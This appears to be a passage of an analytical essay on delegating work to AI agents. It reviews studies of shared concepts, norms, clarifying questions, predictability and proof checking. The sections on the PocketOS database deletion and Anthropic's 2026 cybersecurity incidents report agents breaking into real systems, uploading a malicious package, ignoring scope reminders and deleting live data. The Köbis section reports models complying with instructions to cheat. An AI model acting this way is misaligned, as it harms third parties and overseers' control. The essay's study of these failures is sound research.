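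The retrained models matched people's judgments better. They also got better at learning new categories from a few examples and at handling unfamiliar kinds of images. This supports the idea that sharing people's concepts is useful as well as reassuring, and it shows that designers can reduce a mismatch. However, the evidence concerns how things look, and it is unknown whether the same method would work for ideas such as "the flatmate's food".

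### Everyday norms and other minds

AI models do far better at predicting what people would think of an action. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Pontus Strimling and colleagues asked people in 2025 to rate how appropriate various actions were in 555 everyday situations. They then tested how well AI models and each participant could predict the average rating. GPT-4.5 did better than every participant, and in a second study Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of them.

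None of these models has lived among people, so the result counts against the idea that only someone who has can know what people expect. But the test measures knowledge of average expectations, and those of two people sharing a flat may be nothing like the average. The models also made some of the same mistakes, which suggests shared blind spots that a second AI system would not catch. The norms tested were also familiar ones, and *NormGym* showed that models can be poor at picking up unfamiliar norms.

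Reasoning about what other people know and want is harder to test. Psychologists often use stories in which someone holds a false belief. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who has never looked inside, reads the label. The person or model being tested has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about three-quarters of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, and suggested that this ability might be a by-product of learning language.

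In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman altered a standard test in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". He made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but the older model he tested still answered that Sam expected chocolate. Ullman argued that a machine can pass the standard version by recognising a familiar type of story, so failures should count for more than successes.

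A failed test can also mislead. In a 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs and indirect requests but did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 did very well. It had apparently drawn the right inference but avoided committing to it. The models in these studies are old, but better scores have not settled the dispute because it is about what any score can show.

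A more useful test for delegation is whether a model uses what it infers. In one story from *SimpleToM*, a 2024 study by Yuling Gu and colleagues, Mary picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. GPT-4o was nearly always right when asked whether Mary knows the crisps are mouldy. It was right only about half the time on questions like whether she would pay for the can or report it, and much less often when asked whether her behaviour was reasonable. Reminding it of its first answer greatly improved the later ones. As with the dominoes, the model could use the relevant fact but often did not do so unprompted.

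### Moral judgment

People often rate the moral advice of AI models highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, used dilemmas from the advice column that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes for *The New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's answers as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. The study measured perceived expertise, so a model that writes clearly and considers every side may earn a high rating whether or not its advice is better.

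Models also show biases in their moral choices. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing, even where acting would do more good. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should I throw this medicine away?" and to "Should I keep this medicine?" People do not share this second bias, so they are unlikely to allow for it. Cheung and colleagues think it comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

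*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means giving appropriate answers, while competence means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. The paper identifies three obstacles to testing competence. A model may only be imitating moral reasoning in its training data. Moral decisions involve many details at once, only some of which should change the answer. What counts as a good answer also differs between communities and settings.

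To address this, they propose testing models on cases unlikely to appear in the training data and varying one detail at a time. The paired drawings in *DominoBench* work similarly. A moral test based on the kitchen example might change only whether the flatmate has asked for the medicine to be removed, and then only the colour of the box. A competent agent would change its decision only in the first case.

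### Who will carry out a dishonest instruction

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports 13 studies of moral behaviour in delegated work, with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, which gave them a reason to lie.

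When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules for it, about 75% were. Among those who only set the machine's goal, by choosing a balance between accuracy and profit, just 12–16% were honest. Setting a goal let them profit from a false report without making it themselves or explicitly asking for it.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human delegates and some for AI models. The instructions for machines did not always ask for more cheating than those for humans. But when told to cheat as much as possible, roughly 25–40% of human delegates complied, compared with roughly 60–95% of machines, depending on the model and the task. Warnings against dishonesty reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning named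 the forbidden act and appeared alongside the user's instruction.

The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about principals does not depend on the model, and it complicates the common-ground view. Setting a goal is a form of open delegation, and an agent that shares enough of its principal's outlook to take a hint can cheat on the principal's behalf without being told to. Better understanding makes this easier unless the agent is also willing to refuse.

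### Whether the three rise together

If physical, social and moral competence go together, as Railton argues they do in people, a system strong in one should be strong in the others. AI systems do not appear to fit this pattern. In 2025, leading models predicted everyday norms better than almost any individual, but in late 2026 the best ones still misjudged close cases involving a seesaw. Tenenbaum adds that even small language models can capture the rules of language while falling far short at reasoning and social understanding, and that brain scans show that language is distinct from other kinds of thinking. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a similar separation inside language models.

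The comparison is rough, because the tests are not equally hard. Guessing the average opinion about an everyday act is easier for most people than calculating the torque on a seesaw. To test the bundle argument properly, researchers would need to give the same models physical, social and moral tests that people do about equally well on.

Some of the failures even support the argument. The model Ullman tested misjudged what Sam believed because it ignored the physical fact that people can see through clear plastic. An agent with strong social but weak physical knowledge may therefore do well on questions about people only when the answer doesn't depend on what they can see or reach. I think the evidence shows that an AI can do well on one of physical, social or moral questions and poorly on another, but leaves open whether an agent that has to act can have the same gaps in its understanding.

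### From knowing a norm to acting on it

The best evidence about how AI models act in a home comes from *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put them in charge of a robot in a simulated home. The robot could also use the home's cameras, sensors and appliances. Several of the 20 tasks begin with the same smoke alarm. The cause may be a pan about to catch fire, a pan already on fire, a faulty sensor, or a resident frying dinner, and each calls for a different response. For example, the robot should leave the stove alone if a resident is cooking, but switch it off and call the emergency services if there is a fire.

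The best model, Astra, passed 12 of the 20 tasks. In 42 of the 122 failed attempts across all six models, the model did something the task forbade, such as interrupting the cook, and in 16 it left out an intervention the task required. Astra switched off the stove within about half a second of the alarm, whether or not anyone was cooking. When someone was, it noticed them about 15 seconds later. It had time to look first, since even the overheating pan took nearly three minutes to catch fire. Haste is a less likely explanation for another of its mistakes, in which it photographed a tipped-over watering can and then shut off the house's water supply anyway.

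Astra probably knew the relevant norm, since a model that can discuss smoke alarms could presumably say that people dislike having their dinner interrupted. But it failed to check whether the norm applied before acting.

Not everyone would call this a failure. ElMallah and colleagues decided what the robot must not do, but some householders would rather the robot turned off the stove first and apologised afterwards. After a false alarm, dinner may be cold, but the robot can turn the stove back on. Calling the fire brigade because of a resident's frying pan is a clearer mistake. So is failing to make a necessary emergency call. Gemma, a smaller model, made only one of the 20 emergency calls that its tasks required.

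Models also failed to apply their knowledge in other tests. GPT-4o usually identified what Mary did not know but often failed to use that information. Most of the AI delegates in the Köbis experiments reported false die rolls when told to, although models of that generation could easily have explained why lying is wrong. An agent probably needs to know a norm to follow it reliably in new situations, but knowing the norm is a poor predictor of whether the agent will follow it.

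Good behaviour in one place also doesn't guarantee it in another. In the original house, Gemma left the cook alone both times. ElMallah and colleagues then tested Gemma in ten more homes, and its success rate on comparable tasks fell from 60% to 42%. It switched off the stove in seven of the eight homes where someone was cooking.

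## Whether delegated work fails for lack of shared understanding

Suppose the householder comes home and finds the flatmate's medicine in the bin. The robot has failed, but at least four causes could have produced this result, so the failure was not necessarily due to a lack of shared understanding of medicine or ownership.

| Cause | What happened in the kitchen | Would more information have prevented it? |
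|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | The robot can tell old packages from new ones, but has no idea that someone's health might depend on one | Not by itself |
| Missing fact | The robot would never throw out medicine, but the flatmate keeps the tablets in an unmarked jar and nobody said so | Yes |
| Disregard | The robot read the label, recognised the medicine and cleared the shelf anyway | No |
| Missing skill | The robot tried to move the medicine aside and knocked it into the bin | No |

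Delegated work fails for lack of shared understanding only when the agent is missing a concept or a fact. Researchers can partly separate the causes of failure by counting an agent's failures with complete instructions, then counting again with one fact left out. The extra failures come from the missing fact. If the agent can also ask questions, researchers can see how often it notices that something is missing.

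Earlier work described such problems without measuring them. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve, including how users can convey their goals and how agents can help users check the work. In one example, an agent's fix for a software bug does not meet a requirement to work with older versions. Perhaps nobody mentioned the requirement, or perhaps the agent had been informed of it but could not meet it. The list does not show which explanation is more common.

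### Leaving out details

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two important details from tasks that agents could already do. Agents tried the incomplete versions with and without being able to question a simulated user who knew the missing details. One set had 100 tasks that involved choosing and using software tools. Three of the models had each completed the original version of every task at least once in three attempts, so a lack of skill was unlikely to explain most failures on the incomplete versions.

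| Model | Complete instructions | Details missing | Details missing, but the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |

The figures are the share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts. Asking recovered between 43% and 67% of what each model had lost. Part of the remaining gap may be luck. Three of the models have a perfect score only because the researchers picked tasks those models had already passed, and the models might not pass them all again.

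A larger experiment with newer models shows that the kind of missing detail matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In 20,160 runs, the agents attempted 48 tasks, such as setting file permissions and transcribing audio. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to its constraints, such as a ban on opening certain files, even when the instruction did not mention those constraints.

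| What the instruction left out | Success with complete instructions | Success without the detail | Estimated success if someone had answered the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 76.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context, such as which source to use | 76.5% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 76.5% | 0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the last column is an estimate. For each run, let J be 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let C be 1 if it asked a question and 0 if it did not. F is the same system's average success on that task with complete instructions. Then

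estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks questions in 30 of 100 runs and fails all 30, and succeeds in 10 of the other 70. If it succeeds 80% of the time with complete instructions, the estimated number of successes with its questions answered is 10 + 30 × 0.8 = 34, assuming the answers supply everything it needs.

The table also shows roughly how many of the failures were due to the missing goal. Without a stated goal, 87.5% of runs failed, compared with 23.5% with complete instructions. The missing goal therefore accounts for 64 percentage points, or nearly three-quarters of the failures. The agents' own questions would have recovered about 24 of those points.

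When constraints were missing, agents finished the work 77.5% of the time, about as often as with complete instructions, but they broke an unstated constraint in 95.3% of runs. When the instructions stated the constraints, agents broke them in only 1.3% of runs. They could evidently understand and follow these rules, but they seldom asked about them. Agents can finish a job without knowing about a prohibition, whereas they can't get far without a goal before noticing that something is missing. If a householder forgets to say what to buy, the robot will probably ask, but it may not ask about the flatmate's shelf.

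When a request leaves out details, the resulting work can also pass the principal's checks without meeting the principal's need. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search for sources and write long research reports. They compared three junior researchers' initial questions with the versions they wrote after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the first version had left something out, most often the scope of the question, a technical term or a preference about the answer. When Wen and colleagues removed similar details from test questions, the reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as reliably as before, so checking only the citations would not have revealed the problem.

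Technical terms were missing in 37% of the 176 cases. Some researchers may not have known the right term until they read the first report. If so, those researchers lacked the concept themselves, and a question from the agent might not have helped.

### Why agents seldom ask

Researchers use a model's questions as evidence of whether it is trying to establish common ground. For example, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measures requests for clarification, along with other acts.

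*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real software problems with shortened descriptions and gave a simulated user the full versions. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own. Without an explicit prompt to ask, the models almost never did.

The researchers then mixed full and shortened descriptions and told the agents they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when told that asking questions was critical to success. With the same strong encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions about 93% of the complete descriptions. An agent that asks about everything has not recognised which descriptions are incomplete either. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*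 (2025) accounts for this in its benchmark, where about a quarter of the 1,740 tasks need no clarifying question.

Later models ask more often, but not consistently. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts at the incomplete tool tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of them and never asked on a set of coding tasks. How the instructions described the user also affected how often the model asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described a supervisor waiting to answer, but only 124 when they described a busy executive.

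Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a missing detail was sometimes easier to notice. "The usual milk" is similarly vague.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 kinds of routine maintenance work on software systems and varied how clearly the instruction identified what to change. When the instruction named a unique target, agents did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", they did so in 8.6% of the runs in which they acted and changed the wrong thing in 75.1%.

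How often an agent asked questions depended on its harness as well as its model. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. It presumably understood the tasks equally well in both, so a model that rarely asks questions may still be able to recognise a gap, but work in a harness that makes asking difficult.

The stakes also made little difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction indicated that a mistake would be contained, and in 64% when it indicated that one would affect shared or live systems. Missing information cannot explain this, because the instruction indicated the stakes. The agents may not have understood why the stakes mattered, or they may have understood and acted anyway. Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models and switched off the usual requests for approval, so the rates may not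 apply to the best agents in ordinary use.

### Failing with all the facts

Some agents fail even though they have every fact they need. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal the pieces one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the simulated user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours".

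Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was split across a conversation. Models that received all the pieces at once as a list did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so splitting it up had lost very little information. The models tended to guess at missing details early in the conversation and then rely too heavily on those guesses. Repeating all the pieces at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, which recovered only about half of the loss from the 93.0 it had scored with the original instructions.

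The models may have ignored the later information or been bad at revising an answer, and the scores do not show which. The models are now old, though the two designed to reason at length before answering did no better than the rest. If current agents still have the problem, it will especially affect long tasks, because people often add requirements as they think of them.

Coding agents have shown a similar weakness. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder still searched for the files it needed to change after the user had told it which ones they were. It solved 52% of the problems for which it had this information and 55% of the others.

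### The deleted database

Outside experiments, people usually can't compare a failed task with a second run that had better instructions. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses rely on. A coding agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. It deleted the company's live database and backups, which disrupted the rental businesses.

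Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to an instruction that did not limit the agent to the staging environment. But most engineers would know without being told that a job on the test copy does not permit them to delete live data. The agent may not have known that the database was live, which would be a missing fact. It may not have understood how far its permission extended, which would be closer to a missing concept. Or it may have understood both and gone ahead anyway. In any of these cases, access controls that kept the agent away from live data would have prevented the deletion.

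### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

A more serious set of failures is much better documented. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each exercise asked a model to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

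People had therefore given the models a false premise and left out an important limit. TechSpot reports that a misunderstanding among the people involved was behind the error, so they lacked a shared understanding before any model started work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more blame on the supply chain for such tests than on the models. Anthropic's first account, published in July as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), similarly described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe that real targets were part of the simulation.

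By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also biased in how they interpreted evidence. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the exercise, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but during the exercise the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

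That comparison alone is not quite fair to the model, which, unlike the fresh copies, had spent hours in what it had been told was a simulation. Anyone with good reason to expect a realistic simulation should discount some signs of reality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instructions make a model 99.9% sure that the internet is simulated, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the internet is real. The chance that it is real is then about 0.3% after one piece of evidence and about 69% after seven independent pieces. The evidence in a real exercise is not fully independent, since a very good simulation could produce all of it, but it should still make the model less sure over time that the internet is simulated.

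Mythos 5 appeared to become more sure that its actions would not affect real systems. Anthropic replayed the exercise, paused it at many points and asked the model whether they might. Soon after the model settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By the time it uploaded the package, almost none did. The false premise can explain why the model was sceptical at first, but not why it grew more confident as evidence against the premise built up. Similarly, if the kitchen robot had been told that it was in a showroom full of fake food, it would have a good excuse for binning the first carton. It would have less excuse if it saw the flatmate drink the milk and concluded that the flatmate was an actor.

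The researchers also replayed parts of the exercise with extra information. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real made it much more likely to say that it was real, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. When told plainly that it had reached the public internet, it did not upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

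The clearest evidence that the model disregarded information it had comes from a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder supplied a fact missing from the original instructions. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since reading it. It had the same information in both cases, so a missing fact cannot explain the difference.

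The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model kept interacting with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero. The model already had enough information to doubt its authority, although these drops suggest that it was missing a fact. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether that covered a real company, it always conceded that it lacked permission, but it raised the question by itself in only 1.5% of replays.

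Two of the models had also lost access to their intended targets, which made their tasks impossible. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into other systems. In replays, an internal research model always gave up soon after losing its target if its instructions offered a way to do so without penalty. Some of the harm therefore came from the models having no way to stop, and more shared knowledge about the target would not have given them one.

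Two comparisons suggest that the false premise was only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In a simulated version of the exercise that Anthropic built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so they might behave better on the real internet.

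Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on AI systems to classify their answers. It also regrets that in July it inferred the models' beliefs from what they said they believed. The replay results are more convincing on this point because they measure what the models did when the information changed.

### Which failures each position can claim

The causes of failure in delegated work vary with the task and the instructions, so no single percentage covers all of it. The common-ground view plausibly explains the failures that follow from missing details, which made up nearly three-quarters of failures in the *AM-Bench* runs without a stated goal. But the agents in those runs mostly lacked particular facts about the task, which supports the need for common ground about the work much more than the need for a shared outlook on the world.

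Many of the same failures also fit the tool view, which holds that the user should have given better instructions. Agents rarely broke stated constraints. In most of these cases, the user could have closed the gap by saying more, or the agent could have closed it by asking. The experiments show that the gap caused the failures, but they don't establish whether the user or the agent was responsible for closing it.

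The reliability view best explains failures that remain when the agent has all the information. These include the 23.5% of *AM-Bench* runs that failed with complete instructions, and the replays in which Mythos 5 carried on after a reminder. Testing can reveal such failures, and restricting access can limit the harm. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

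A defender of the common-ground view could reply that disregard is a sign of different values, since someone who cared enough about strangers would have checked whether they were real. Much of the Mythos 5 case would then support the common-ground view. The model's behaviour only partly fits this reading. It usually stopped when given a plain statement or a fresh reminder, which suggests that it gave some weight to the limits but lost track of them as it worked. People who share the same values can also lose track of limits when they are absorbed in a task.

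None of the experiments shows how often agents fail because they lack a concept. Pu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that agents could do when fully informed, which excludes any task that required a concept the agents lacked. Researchers could distinguish missing concepts from missing facts by giving people the same incomplete instructions. If human contractors also opened the protected files when nobody had forbidden it, the instructions would be at fault. If they left the files alone, they would be drawing on an understanding that the agents either lacked or failed to use.

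## Whether people can predict and check systems that think differently

On the reliability view, an agent can represent a task in any way, as long as people can predict when it will succeed or can check its work. One of these may be enough for a householder. A householder who can easily see whether a robot bought oat milk does not need to predict whether it will, and can stop checking once long experience shows that the robot always buys the right carton. Predicting and checking both become harder when an agent makes mistakes that a person would not make.

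### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can test an agent on every task it might be given, so people guess how it will do from the tasks they have seen it perform. They judge one another the same way. Someone who can solve college physics problems can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, but may know nothing about Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what happens when people judge AI models this way.

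One thought experiment involves two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The arithmetic model can do no other mathematics. The calculus model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn before it. A user soon learns to give the arithmetic model only arithmetic. But after seeing the calculus model solve advanced problems, the user gives it every kind of problem, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

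Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and each right answer earns $1 while each wrong answer loses $3. The arithmetic model gets 100 questions right and earns $100. The calculus model gets 200 right and 100 wrong, so it loses $100, even though it can do everything the arithmetic model can and more. If each wrong answer lost only 50 cents, the calculus model would earn $150 and be the better choice.

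To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, showed them an answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer did not change people's predictions. When people did generalise, they were sometimes wrong in ways that would be surprising if they were judging a human. For example, Llama-2 tracked footballers as they swapped positions, then failed at an almost identical puzzle.

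The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the results. For a single question, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's confidence that it will be right, and α is the extra weight on wrong answers. Someone who uses a model whenever they are at least 50% sure of it has an α of 1, and someone who insists on being 99% sure has an α of 99. Each model's average is then divided by the best it could have achieved, so that a perfect score is 1.

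| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | User needs to be 90% sure | User needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when mistakes mattered little and lowest when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

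However, the margins are small. The scores in the last column depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and they imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of all three models. Because each score is divided by the best possible score, GPT-4's score doesn't reflect that it made fewer mistakes, so it could rank last and still mislead people least often. It is safer to conclude that greater ability did not make a model's mistakes easier to foresee. The models date from 2023 or earlier. The confidence figures are estimates from a small language model trained on the survey, and they apply to people who have seen only one answer.

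### When an update moves the mistakes

A householder who has lived with a robot for a year has seen far more than one answer, but that experience is with a particular version of the robot's software. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the people who use it do worse. Participants learned when a simulated adviser tended to be wrong and overruled it in those cases. When a more accurate version made different mistakes, they relied on it in cases where it was wrong.

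Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old robot sorts 80 of every 100 items correctly, and the householder has learned to check only the other 20. The new robot sorts 90 correctly, but these include only 72 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 90%. The householder caught all 20 of the old robot's mistakes. The new robot makes only ten, but the householder misses eight of them because they are among the 80 items that go unchecked.

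Developers can make updates less surprising by training each new version to avoid new kinds of mistakes, though this usually gives up some accuracy. They could also tell users what has changed. Neither solution requires the robot to think like a person, but an update would surprise its owner less if the robot made the same kinds of mistakes as people.

### Confidence and over-reliance

An agent could make itself easier to predict by saying how sure it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people AI models' answers to questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers changed the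 wording to reflect the model's internal confidence.

This remedy requires honest signals but not shared concepts. It works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and models tested on the *DominoBench* drawings were often confident when they were wrong.

Experience does not reliably correct people's estimates either. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They expected the tools to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. Those tools are now far out of date, and current ones may well save time, but the programmers misjudged the effect of tools they had just used.

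Surveys of users are therefore weak evidence about what an agent can do. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from such surveys. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on later evidence that included its own tests.

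### How much success varies between tasks

Records of completed work are more informative, and they show that an agent's success depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that, between August and mid-October, coding agents given tasks by the company's researchers succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

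An agent that usually fails can be about as predictable as one that usually succeeds. Someone who always predicted success at monitoring would be wrong 21% of the time, and someone who always predicted failure at writing the code would be wrong 25% of the time. Results are hardest to predict when the chance of success is close to even. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents had become more useful and, in this sense, less predictable, because someone who knew only these rates and always predicted failure would have been wrong twice as often in October as in March.

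EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rate therefore depends on how well people choose tasks as well as how well agents do them, a point Vafa and colleagues make with their two models. Another company using the same agents might get worse results if its staff were less skilled at choosing tasks.

Professional evaluators have trouble predicting the strongest models too. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR did not have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)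 had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Checking can make up for poor prediction, but how well it does so depends on the check. If the check is imperfect, the principal still has to consider how often the agent succeeds. Suppose, for simplicity, that every failed attempt at OpenAI's two tasks looked finished, and that a reviewer caught nine out of ten failures and never rejected good work. Of 100 monitoring jobs, the reviewer would accept 79 good ones and about two bad ones. Of 100 coding jobs, the reviewer would accept 25 good ones and seven or eight bad ones, so nearly a quarter of the accepted code would be faulty.

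In mathematics, a computer program can check a proof almost perfectly. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on computer calculation. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts that Georges Gonthier rewrote it in 2005 as about 60,000 lines for Rocq, a program that checks every logical step. Someone who doubts the theorem can now trust the checker instead of having to follow the argument.

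Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if an AI model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify. A proof that passes is therefore valid even if the agent that wrote it shares no concepts with people or wants to deceive them.

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The classification shows that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages, which hardly anyone could read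 in full. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The computer-checked proof is more reliable than the human one, and a mathematician who wants to use the theorem only has to understand what it states.

Whether that is enough depends on what the mathematician wants. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, which they believe harms mathematics. In June, Harris (2026) had similarly written in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

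This seriously limits the reliability view, but only for some goals. An engineer who just needs to know that a theorem is true can delegate the whole proof, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true needs an explanation that uses concepts she has or can learn. Similarly, a robot that cooks dinner perfectly doesn't help a householder who wants to learn to cook.

### Stating what to prove

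Programmers can use the same method to prove that software has a particular property. Until recently, this took so much expert work that few did. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found.

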